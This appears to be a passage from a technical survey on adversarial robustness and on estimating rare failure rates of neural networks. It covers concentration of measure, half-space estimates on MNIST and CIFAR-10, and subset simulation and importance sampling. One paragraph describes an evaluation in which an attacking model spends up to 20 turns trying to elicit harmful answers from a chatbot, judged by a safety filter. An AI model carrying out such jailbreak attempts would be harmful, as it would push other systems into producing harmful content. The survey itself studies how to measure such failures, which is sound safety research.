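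Real data may also lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. As an extreme case, let t be a random angle and let each input be the list of 1,000 numbers √2 cos t, √2 sin t, √2 cos 2t, √2 sin 2t and so on, up to √2 sin 500t. These inputs lie on a closed curve, but their coordinates have equal variance and no correlation, and every input is √1,000, or about 31.6, from the center. If the model fails on one thousandth of the curve, a typical input is about 44.7 from the nearest failure. Rescaling cannot straighten the curve because it only stretches or shrinks whole directions.

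The effective dimension is 1,000 in the last two cases, and in the cluster case once the inputs are rescaled. A high effective dimension therefore guarantees nearby failures only if the distribution is also known to be Gaussian or log-concave.

Text raises a different problem because its tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model reads, depend heavily on one another. Tokens have no standard deviation to rescale, so the natural measure of distance is the number of tokens that differ, called the Hamming distance. Mahloujifar and colleagues' limit on this distance requires independent parts. If a text had 1,000 independent tokens and the failure rate were 10⁻³, an average input would be at most 59 tokens from a failure. But suppose one document in a thousand is in Welsh, the rest are in English, and the model fails on exactly the Welsh ones. Turning a typical document into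 a failure would then mean replacing nearly all of its tokens.

The random numbers that a language model uses to choose its words are independent, so the theorem does apply to them. For a fixed prompt, if one output in a thousand is harmful, changing a small share of the random numbers can make a typical output harmful. But as with rescaling, the meaning of distance changes. It now measures how many random numbers differ, and changing one early number can alter every word after it.

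### Localized data

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem on changes of label does not require equal variance, but it weakens as U, the highest density of a class, increases. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) studied data for which U is enormous. It calls a distribution "concentrated" if at least 1 − δ of its probability lies in a set S whose volume is at most Ce^(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) renamed such distributions "localized" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

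A distribution can be localized and still have concentration of measure. The 2024 paper illustrates this with inputs spread evenly over a cube of side length a inside the unit cube. If a is less than 1, the data become more localized as the dimension n grows, but their concentration in Hamming distance does not depend on a. Straight-line distances shrink in proportion to a.

Suppose a = 0.9 and n = 784, and two classes each fill half of the smaller cube. The data occupy about 10⁻³⁶ of the unit cube's volume, so Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives no information until ε reaches about 5. Applied to the smaller cube alone, the same theorem places nearly 99% of each class within 0.9 of a change of label. The formula is uninformative on the unit cube because the data fill so little of it, even though the boundary between the classes is equally close in both cases.

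### When a robust classifier exists

Pal and colleagues prove two theorems that connect localization to robust classifiers. They call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it correctly labels an input and every point within ε of it. The inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and none is within ε of the ball's surface.

By one theorem, an (ε, δ)-robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized. To prove this, let A be the region where the classifier assigns that class's label. Any input that robustly receives this label must lie in A, at least ε from the edge. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volumes of sets to the volume of their sum, this inner region has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of A's volume, or about 10⁻³⁶ for ε = 0.1 and n = 784. If the K classes are equally common, every class must be localized, with Kδ in place of δ.

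Pal and colleagues use this theorem to suggest that natural images are localized, since people recognize them reliably despite small changes. The theorem is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the assumption that no input is within ε of the ball's surface already confines the data to a smaller ball with (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume. A robust classifier only reduces the constant C from the volume of the whole ball to the volume of A.

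The 2024 paper drops this assumption and proves a similar theorem for attackers who can change up to k pixels by any amount. The volume is then at most Ce^(−k²/n), where C is at least 1. For 10 of 784 pixels, this bound is at least 0.88, so robustness to such changes requires very little localization.

The other theorem gives a condition under which a robust classifier exists. In addition to localization, Pal and colleagues require that at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of the sets that hold the other classes, because localized classes might all occupy the same small region. A classifier can then give label k to every point within ε of class k's set but not within ε of any other class's set. If an input is in its own class's set and more than 2ε from the others, every point within ε of it gets the correct label. The classifier therefore fails to be robust on at most δ + γ of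 inputs.

This proof derives the classifier's robustness from the separation between classes and never uses the volume of the sets. The theorem also provides no way to find the sets from data. Pal and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that their results do not contradict proofs that finding a robust classifier can be computationally hard.

### A class packed around a pole

Pal and colleagues construct an example on the unit sphere for which the bounded-density theorem gives no information. Class 1 lies within 0.1 radians of a pole, and its density at angle θ from the pole is proportional to 1/(sin θ)ⁿ⁻². This exactly cancels the growth of the sphere's area with θ, so every angle from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common.

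Under Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the sphere, an input can be pushed across the boundary with probability at least 1 minus a multiple of the highest density. The density of class 1 is infinite at the pole, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound for any ε. A flat cut at an angle of 0.1 separates the classes perfectly. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.01 can push only the nearest tenth of class 1 across the cut, along with a negligible share of class 2 in high dimensions. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.1 can push every input of class 1 across.

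In the example, the median distance from class 1 to the boundary is 0.05 in any number of dimensions. If two classes each covered half of the sphere evenly, the median distance would shrink as dimensions were added, to about 0.67/√n in n dimensions. This is 0.067 in 100 dimensions, slightly more than in the example, and 0.0067 in 10,000.

This robustness depends on the density peaking at the pole. If class 1 were spread evenly over the same small cap in 100 dimensions, it would still occupy less than 10⁻⁹⁹ of the sphere, but nearly all of it would lie near the cap's edge, at a median distance of only 0.0007 from the boundary. Pal and colleagues get much greater robustness by concentrating the two classes around opposite poles. If each class's angles are spread evenly between its pole and the equator, the median distance to the boundary is 0.79 in any number of dimensions.

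Localization alone does not determine whether failures are close to typical inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that image classes were strongly localized and became more so at higher resolutions, yet the changes needed to cause errors generally got smaller.

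## Measurements of concentration in real image data

Nobody has a formula for the probability distribution of real images, so researchers use samples to estimate how far a failure set of a given probability can lie from a typical image. On the standard image datasets, they have found such sets much farther away than the failures of trained networks are.

### Two half-spaces in MNIST

Images of handwritten digits vary far more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues measured this on MNIST with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. The first 100 of the 784 directions accounted for most of the variance. None of them can have more variance than the first, so the effective dimension is unlikely to be much above 100 and could be far lower.

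They then built a failure set that was as far from typical images as they could make it. They took the half-space facing the direction of greatest variance and placed its edge so that 1% of the training images lay inside. On separate test images, the half-space again held about 1%, and the mean distance to it was 6.59. (A set made up of a few individual test images might be farther still from the rest, but it would have almost no probability under the distribution that produced them.)

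| Failure set on MNIST | Failure rate | Mean distance to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space facing the direction of greatest variance | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space facing a direction of low variance | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | about 5.0 |

The low-variance half-space is a hundred times less probable than the other but nearly 80 times closer. The adversarially trained network makes twice as many errors as the ordinary one, but they are almost four times as far away. Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to the adversarially trained network's errors to be somewhat smaller, since searches can miss the nearest error. On the concentric spheres, by contrast, distance and failure rate followed nearly the same curve for every network.

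The first half-space is a counterexample to any claim that every 1% failure set lies within, say, 6.5 of a typical MNIST image. The ordinary network's failures are therefore much closer to typical images than the geometry of the data requires. The true limit could be higher than 6.59, because Gilmer and colleagues considered only half-spaces.

### Searching for the set that expands least

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a general method for such estimates. Given a probability α and a distance ε, the method looks for the set with probability at least α whose ε-expansion has the smallest probability. If a model's failure rate is at least α, the share of inputs within ε of a failure is at least this minimum.

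The method estimates each probability as the fraction of sample images in a set, and searches only a simple family of sets. A very flexible set could wind between the sample images and seem to expand very little, then expand much more on new images. Mahloujifar and colleagues saw a large discrepancy of this kind with sets defined by a neural network. They used unions of balls for straight-line distance, and everything outside a union of boxes for distance measured by the largest change to any coordinate. They proved that the smallest expansion within these families approaches the true minimum as the number of balls or boxes and the number of samples grow together.

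The search with boxes relies on images forming dense groups. If a failure set includes any part of a dense group, its expansion soon covers the whole group. The algorithm therefore ranks training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbor, keeps those with the smallest distances, sorts them into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. Everything outside the boxes is the failure set. The algorithm uses binary search to choose how many images to keep, and computes the final estimate on separate test images.

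On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues allowed each color value to change by up to 8/255 of its full range. They found a set containing 14.2% of the test images, which grew to 29.2% when they included images that these changes could move into the set. A leading robust network from 2018 misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images and 53.0% of images after an attack. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 of the full range, a set containing 1.35% of the images grew to 8.3%. The corresponding robust network misclassified 1.2% of images before an attack and 10.7% after.

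Apart from sampling error, the true minimum on CIFAR-10 is at most 29.2% and may be much lower. The network's true figure is at least 53.0%, because an attack can miss failures. Concentration therefore leaves at least 23.8 percentage points of that figure unexplained.

The gap on MNIST is much smaller, and Mahloujifar and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was close to the limit. That does not follow if a better search could find a set that expands less. The MNIST gap was already large when changes were measured by straight-line distance. Allowing changes of up to 1.5 expanded a set containing 1.1% of images to 2.1%, while an attack on a robust network succeeded on 20% of images.

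### Estimates from half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues found such sets in 2021 by searching half-spaces instead of boxes. Consider the half-space of points x for which w·x + b ≤ 0, where w is a list of weights. If each coordinate can change by at most ε, then w·x can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The distance from a point outside the half-space is therefore

(w·x + b)/Σ|wᵢ|.

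A half-space expands slowly if images vary widely along its normal vector w and the absolute values of w's entries have a small sum. The algorithm starts with the principal components and raises their entries to various powers, which changes how strongly the largest entries dominate. It then keeps the half-space that expands least.

Prescott and colleagues tested both methods on 30,000 draws from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, where theory gives the exact answer. If every coordinate can change by up to 1, a set with 5% of the probability must grow to at least 26.0%. The half-space method gave 26.4%, and the box method gave 89.8%.

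On CIFAR-10, one half-space grew only from 5.2% to 6.3% for changes of up to 8/255. The best earlier result with boxes, at a similar starting size, was growth from 5.9% to 18.1%. On MNIST, a half-space grew from 1.25% to 1.75%, so the 2018 network was not close to the limit after all.

Such an estimate can be wrong for three reasons: the best set may not be a half-space, the algorithm may miss the best half-space, or the sample may be unrepresentative. The first two can only make the estimate too high. Sampling error can make it too high or too low, but Prescott and colleagues estimated each half-space's growth on separate test images. Several thousand training images were enough to bring the estimates close to α, the lowest possible value.

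A classifier with this failure set would mislabel every image in the half-space and label every other image correctly. Building it directly would require knowing the true label of every image. Prescott and colleagues leave open whether a network could learn such a classifier from data.

### How robust networks have improved

Robust networks have improved considerably since 2018. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 74% of images after a standard set of four attacks. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28% by modifying a trained network to replace small variations in each internal feature with that feature's average value. The resulting network, which correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered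 images, was still the most robust in the public ranking that Bunzel (2026) analyzed in *VanillaBench*.

On MNIST, a network described in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) classified 96.3% of images correctly under attack. Stronger attacks lowered the measured accuracy of the 2018 network. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) reports that the best evaluation at the time put it at 88.0%.

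| Data and largest change | Failure set | Failure rate | Share with a failure in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boxes, Mahloujifar and colleagues | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Half-space, Prescott and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust network, 2018 | 12.7% | at least 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust network, 2024 | 6.4% | at least 24.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Boxes, Mahloujifar and colleagues | 1.35% | 8.3% |
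| MNIST, 0.3 | Half-space, Prescott and colleagues | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Robust network, 2018 | 1.2% | at least 12.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Robust network, 2020 | 0.7% | at least 3.7% |

On both datasets, the newer networks do better under attack than the sets that Mahloujifar and colleagues built to match the 2018 networks, but still much worse than the half-spaces.

Part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 arises because benchmarks treat the original label as correct even after an attack has altered the image. The concentration estimates count a failure only if the model's label is wrong for the altered image. In a small trial with people, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. Subtracting ten points from the 2024 network's 24.7% would still leave 14.7%, more than twice the half-space's 6.3%.

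Larger networks and datasets alone are unlikely to close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, which is about human accuracy. They estimated that reaching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data.

### The same images at several resolutions

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and they differ in content as well as in size. To isolate the effect of dimension, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues produced each of their images at several resolutions. They used three collections:

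- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify the generator.

They first measured how localized each class was. For each class, they drew a box around all its images, aligned with the principal components, and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n,

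where n is the number of color values in an image. If λ is 0.80, the sides of the box have a geometric mean of e^(−0.80), or 0.45 of the full brightness range. On VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96, where the mean side was only 0.05. It rose from 0.82 to 2.27 on Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 on ResynthDB.

These values make the bounded-density theorem of Shafahi and colleagues useless here. If a class lies inside its box, its highest density is at least e^(λn), so the theorem gives no guarantee until the mean squared change per color value reaches about λ/π. For VegSeed, this corresponds to a typical change of about half the full brightness range at 32×32 pixels and 96% of it at 96×96. Real attacks typically needed changes of 0.1% to 1%.

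The measurement of λ has several weaknesses. Most boxes would have had zero volume with so few original images, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used flips, rotations, crops, filters and compression to produce at least 30,000 images per class. They describe the added images as a numerical device and do not claim that these images represent the true distribution. A box that encloses every sample can also have far more volume than the region the images occupy, which makes λ too low.

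Having barely more images than dimensions has the opposite effect, because it makes the thinnest sides of the box look too short. For Gaussian data and 30,000 independent images, this would add about 0.4 to λ at 96×96 and 0.03 at 32×32. Both amounts are small compared with the measured rise of 2.1 on VegSeed, but the effect could be larger there because altered copies of each class's 300 original photographs are not independent.

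Much of the rise also has little to do with differences between classes. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew boxes around samples from the whole VegSeed collection, λ rose from 0.43 to 2.31. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so higher resolution adds many directions in which images vary little. The boxes for single classes shrank somewhat faster than those for whole collections, but a robust classifier also needs classes to be far enough apart, which the study did not measure.

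### Attacks at higher resolution

For the attacks, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used images 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels wide. They trained four network architectures at each resolution in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with each image compressed first, and with noise removed from each image first. Doing this for three image collections produced 192 networks. They attacked each network in small steps and stopped at the first error. They recorded the mean squared change per color value that was enough for the attack to succeed on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly.

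The table gives this figure for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions, along with the equivalent straight-line distance.

| Collection | Mean squared change, 64×64 | Mean squared change, 400×400 | Distance, 64×64 | Distance, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.3 |

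The change needed per color value fell by a factor of 6 to 22. Individual networks followed the same trend, with a few exceptions. The straight-line distance rose because there were 39 times as many values to change. Distances between whole images also grow with resolution, by a factor of about six here, so failures got closer relative to the distance between images. If images filled the cube evenly, the theorem's limit on straight-line distance would stay the same, and the corresponding limit on the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39.

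The study also covers attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that, for classes of bounded density, reaching a label that covers a share V of the cube adds at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the distance. If 15 labels have equal shares, this bound is about 0.93 in any number of dimensions. Their measurements of λ undermine the assumption of bounded density, but the extra distance was moderate in practice. Averaged over target labels, the mean squared change was 2.2 to 3.9 times as large as for an attack that accepted any wrong label, so the distance was 1.5 to 2 times as large. This ratio fell between the lowest and highest resolutions on VegSeed and Food-30 but rose on ResynthDB.

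### Whether data or networks bring failures close

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the properties of neural networks. The trend appeared in very different image collections and under every defense they tried, which favors a general cause. But the networks had much in common. For example, three of the four architectures were pretrained on ImageNet.

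Other results suggest that failures are close because of the networks. On Food-30 at 64×64, adversarial training multiplied the mean squared change needed to fool ResNet-50 by 23, which put its failures nearly five times as far away on the same images. The half-spaces on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also show that failures on these data can be much farther away than they are for any network in the comparison.

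Higher resolution does not force failures closer to correctly classified images either. Suppose a classifier for 256×256 images averages each 4×4 block of pixels and passes the result to a classifier trained at 64×64. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change per color value, so the combined classifier would be at least as robust by that measure as the 64×64 one, and about as accurate. On VegSeed, however, the most robust 256×256 network could withstand only a ninth of the mean squared change that the most robust 64×64 network could.

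Averaging would discard the fine detail that can make high-resolution networks more accurate, and the networks for smaller images were typically less accurate on unaltered images. Learning to use fine detail may therefore make networks easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest something similar for ResynthDB, where the effect was largest and the clues to an image's source are probably faint.

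Salvatore and colleagues also attribute the lack of robustness to the network. In their experiments, robustness correlated with the dimension of the regions that the network confidently assigns to each class, and training can reduce that dimension.

The evidence therefore suggests that the networks are the main cause. However, the half-spaces show only that failure sets far from typical images exist, not that training can produce them. A trained network probably makes many of its errors near the boundaries between classes, and those errors may have to lie closer to typical images than a half-space chosen to be far from them.

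### Failure rates too low for these datasets

None of these studies measures a very low failure rate. The searches for slowly expanding sets all used sets containing at least 1% of the images. The low-variance half-space in MNIST, at 0.01%, amounts to one image in a test set of 10,000. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had about 450 test images for VegSeed and 1,740 for ResynthDB. By the rule of three, a network with no errors on those images could still have a failure rate as high as about 0.7% on VegSeed or 0.2% on ResynthDB.

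The results for common failures may not hold for rare ones, which may lie in a small cluster or a long tail from which the sample contains few images. A sample would need about 100 million images to include 100 from a set with probability 10⁻⁶.

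## Rare-event estimators tested on image classifiers

Subset simulation can estimate a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% from tens of thousands of samples, compared with 100 million for direct sampling. It requires a measure of how close each input comes to failing. Since 2018, researchers have tried this method and several alternatives on neural networks, nearly always by adding random noise to one input at a time.

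### How subset simulation works

Subset simulation, also called multilevel splitting, needs a score s(x) that rises as an input gets closer to failing and reaches zero when it fails. Image classifiers provide one. They compute a number for each label and choose the label with the highest number, so the score can be the highest number among the other labels minus the number for the correct label. The method has five steps:

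1. Draw N inputs at random and compute their scores.
2. Set a threshold that a tenth of the inputs reach, and discard the others.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy through a series of small random steps (a Markov chain), rejecting any step that takes its score below the threshold. The copies spread out until they resemble N new draws from the inputs above the threshold.
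5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the threshold reaches zero.

If the thresholds are L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K = 0, the failure rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

μ(E) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_K₋₁).

Every factor is 0.1 except the last, which is the share of the final sample that fails.

Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian, the failure set is a half-space whose boundary is 4.75 from the center, and the score rises steadily in that direction. The thresholds then lie about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 from the center. The probability of exceeding the first threshold is 0.1, and each later threshold reduces it by another factor of ten, so the failure probability is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

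If the draws at each level were independent, each factor of 0.1 would add 9/N to the squared relative error, for a total of 54/N. A relative error of 10% would then take 5,400 draws per level, or about 32,000 in total, instead of 10⁸. Cérou and Guyader (2014) proved in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that, for large N, choosing the thresholds from the sample is as precise as fixing the best thresholds in advance.

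These counts leave out the Markov chain steps, each of which runs the model once. At 1,000 steps per copy, the example takes about 27 million model runs, roughly a quarter of what direct sampling needs. The advantage is much greater for rarer failures. At a rate of 10⁻¹², the same calculation gives about 120 million runs, compared with 10¹⁴ for direct sampling.

Steps are harder to choose in high dimensions. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, part of the documentation for a statistics library, warns that the standard Metropolis–Hastings rule for accepting steps becomes inefficient as dimension grows. Suppose each step adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every coordinate of a standard Gaussian point in 784 dimensions. Almost every step moves the point outside the thin shell where typical inputs lie, and the rule accepts fewer than one step in 10¹¹. Dividing the new point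 by √(1 + 0.5²) restores its typical length and solves this problem for Gaussian inputs, but steps that fall below the threshold are still rejected.

### The first tests on neural networks

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied subset simulation to neural networks. For images, their input distribution was uniform over all changes of up to ε per pixel to a single image. A network may have no failures within this range, in which case the threshold would never reach zero, so they stopped the simulation once the running estimate of the failure probability fell below a chosen floor and reported a probability of zero.

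Webb and colleagues' most thorough check used a network with only six inputs, which predicts whether two cars will collide. The network should satisfy 500 properties, each over a specified range of inputs. Formal verification, which determines by exact calculation whether any input violates a property, had shown that 172 could fail. Webb and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from each range, with 10,000 draws per level and 1,000 steps per copy. They found violations of all 172 properties and reported zero for the other 328. Direct sampling with 10¹⁰ draws took about 3 minutes per property, compared with 3 seconds for their method, and found no violations of the eight rarest.

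The two methods agreed closely on the more common violations, with rates down to about 3 × 10⁻⁷. In the eight cases that direct sampling missed, formal verification confirms that violations exist but does not measure their probability.

Webb and colleagues compared their estimates with those from direct sampling, using 5 × 10⁹ samples for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and 5 million for a CIFAR-100 network of about two million parameters. The estimates agreed wherever direct sampling found enough failures. At lower failure rates, they could check only that their estimates stabilized as they added steps. Rarer failures needed more steps, and so did CIFAR-10, which has four times as many dimensions as MNIST.

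The lowest failure rates appear in an experiment on an MNIST network during training to resist small changes to its input. The algorithm's floor was set to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. An image with no failures within the allowed range of changes always ends up at the floor, so the share of images there is an upper limit on the share with no failures. A certification method gives a lower limit, but it ran out of memory for changes larger than 0.1. No independent method could confirm a rate anywhere near the floor.

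### Using the network's gradient

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, reduced the number of model runs by testing only whether the failure rate was below a set level. Random steps are slow in high dimensions because few of them raise the score much, so Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, used the network's gradient to guide the steps. The gradient gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, and computing it takes little more work than running the network.

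A hard threshold gives the gradient nothing to work with, since it treats all inputs above it alike. Tit and colleagues replaced it with a gradual preference. Let V(x) be the amount by which the score falls short of zero, so that V is 0 for failures. They weight each input by e^(−βV(x)). At β = 0 this leaves the input distribution unchanged, and as β grows it leaves only failures. The average weight,

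Z(β) = average of e^(−βV(x)) over the input distribution,

therefore falls from 1 to the failure rate. The algorithm raises β in stages, estimates the ratio of each Z to the previous one from the current sample, and multiplies the ratios. Between stages it moves the points by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives each point a random push and then follows the gradient for several steps. A simpler variant, Langevin sampling, follows it for one.

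The true failure rate was known exactly only for a linear model, where it was 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹². At 10⁻⁶, the gradient methods were more accurate with few model runs, but the difference vanished as the number of runs grew. At 10⁻¹², they remained much more accurate even as the number of runs grew.

Tit and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.15 per pixel to one MNIST image and used a very long run of their own method as the reference. Webb and colleagues' method gave estimates that were far too low with few steps, and needed at least 500 steps per level to approach the reference. Both gradient methods came close to the reference with 5 moves per stage, and Langevin sampling was slightly more efficient. Tit and colleagues count each gradient as two model runs, so the gradients for 5 Langevin moves count as about 10 runs per point.

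They also tested one image on each of two ImageNet networks. On one of them, ResNet18, the older method returned a failure rate of zero even with many points and steps, while the gradient methods found failures. The zero estimate was therefore wrong, but there is no independent reference for checking the positive estimates.

### Importance sampling from several failure points

Importance sampling avoids Markov chains by drawing inputs near known failures and reweighting them. A Gaussian centered on the design point works well when the failure set is a single half-space, but a network's failure set may have many separate parts. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) finds a point for each part that needs one.

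The search for dominating points begins with the failure nearest the center of the input distribution, with distance measured in standard deviations. It draws a plane through that point, perpendicular to the line from the center, and discards everything beyond the plane. It then finds the nearest failure in what remains and repeats the process until no failures are left. The proposal distribution is an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians, one centered on each dominating point.

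The search has to be exact, which is possible for networks built from rectified linear units. Each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, and a binary variable can record which. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear. An integer-programming solver can search over them and prove that it has found the nearest failure. The number of variables grows in proportion to the size of the network, but the solving time can grow exponentially.

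Missing a dominating point can produce an estimate that is too low but has a narrow confidence interval. In the earlier example of two equally probable half-spaces, the estimate was half the true rate, but the error can be far larger. Suppose one half-space is 4.26 from the center of a standard Gaussian, with probability 10⁻⁵, and the opposite one is 5.2 away, with probability 10⁻⁷. A tester who knows only about the farther one centers the proposal there and takes 50,000 draws. Her 95% confidence interval is about ±2%, but her estimate is a hundred times too low because almost certainly none of the draws reach the nearer half-space. Direct sampling with the same number of draws would have about a 40% chance of finding a failure there. Cérou and Guyader also warn that importance sampling can do worse than direct sampling when a rare event can happen in more than one likely way.

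If a draw does land in the missed region, its weight can be very large, and the estimate jumps. Bai and colleagues prove that their full mixture avoids this problem. As failures get rarer, the number of draws it needs for a given relative error grows at most polynomially in the failure threshold, while the number needed for direct sampling grows exponentially. The guarantee is asymptotic and holds for a fixed network, so it does not give the number of draws needed for a particular failure rate.

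In their largest test, they added Gaussian noise to one example from a telescope dataset that describes each image with 10 numbers instead of pixels. A random forest had 53 dominating points, and a network with two layers of only 20 units had 217. They judged the estimates accurate because the confidence intervals were narrow. Narrow intervals are good evidence of accuracy only if the search has found every dominating point, as the example of the two half-spaces shows.

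In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) replace the exact search with an adversarial attack, which is much faster. They acknowledge that their method depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

### Learning the score from examples

Many kinds of failure have no obvious score, so *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns one. It converts each input into a list of numbers taken from a model's internal representations, then uses labeled examples to find where failures lie in that space. The score can be, for example, an input's position along the line from the center of the normal examples to the center of the failures. Subset simulation then proceeds as usual with this score.

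The first test used random perturbations of 100 MNIST images. A million direct draws per image gave a reference average failure rate of 0.403%. Five learned scores gave averages between 0.402% and 0.403%, while a traditional version of subset simulation gave 0.964%. The average error per image was about 400 to 500 times smaller with the learned scores than with the traditional version.

This is weak evidence about rare failures, because at a rate of 0.4%, direct sampling reaches a relative error of 10% with about 25,000 draws, while the learned scores used more than 660,000 queries per image. Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the traditional method's error to a badly chosen threshold, so the result may reflect that setting more than subset simulation itself. On the same kind of images, Webb and colleagues found close agreement with direct sampling.

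The other test used Llama-Guard-3-8B, Meta's safety filter, which classifies text as safe or unsafe. An attacking model had up to 20 turns to elicit harmful answers from a chatbot, and an attack succeeded if the filter gave an answer more than an 80% probability of being unsafe. Success rates ranged from 5% to 25%. To make success rare, Wang, Dong and colleagues assumed that only a share η of users attack, and multiplied the success rate by η. With η = 10⁻³, the reference rates were between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

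A high score does not always mean a successful attack, so they corrected the estimate using labeled data. If A is the set of high-scoring texts and T the set of successful attacks, then

P(T) = P(A) × P(T | A) / P(A | T).

The best score's estimates differed from the reference by 2.6% on average, well within the reference's uncertainty of about 28%. But the correction already contains most of the information about how often high scores coincide with real successes. With the old correction, the estimate for another style of attack was 42% too low. Recomputing the correction from labeled examples of the new attacks reduced the error to 3%.

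The choice of score mattered even more. The score with the smallest error on MNIST had an average relative error of about 4,000% on the safety filter. Another score that had worked well on MNIST produced estimates of about 70% of the reference rate at sample sizes of both 20,000 and 500,000.

*SCARCE* also guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the final estimate is at most 20 times the true probability of the event that the score defines, provided the estimate at each level is not too high on average. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

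### When the score misleads

Subset simulation discards nine-tenths of its sample at every level, so it can lose an entire failure region if inputs near that region have low scores. Suppose inputs follow a standard Gaussian and a model fails on two opposite half-spaces. On the right, the score rises steadily and reaches zero at a distance of 4.75 from the center, which gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. On the left, the score falls until a distance of 3.72, then jumps above zero, which gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

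With 1,000 draws per level, the initial sample contains no failure on the left in about 90% of runs. The first threshold then removes every point on that side, and small steps cannot cross back. These runs give estimates of about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times too low. In most of the other runs, a single draw lands on the left, its copies multiply at each level, and the estimate is about 10⁻³, ten times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but a tester who makes five runs has a 60% chance of getting five similar estimates near 10⁻⁶. Several of these studies report small differences between runs, but this does not prove that their estimates are accurate.

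Breitung (2019), in *The geometry of limit state function graphs and subset simulation*, gives counterexamples from structural engineering in which subset simulation's unstated assumptions about the failure region do not hold. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, propose splitting the simulation into branches when the chains cannot explore the whole space. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling for failures in several regions. Such methods can keep track of separate regions once a run has found them, but if no draw reaches a region and the score gives no sign of it, the estimate leaves that region out.

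### From noisy copies to natural images

The table lists the tests on trained models. Its last column gives the lowest failure rate that the reference could measure with a relative error of 10%.

| Test | Input distribution | Dimensions | Reference | Lowest rate checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, collision network | Uniform over a range | 6 | 10¹⁰ direct draws | 10⁻⁸ |
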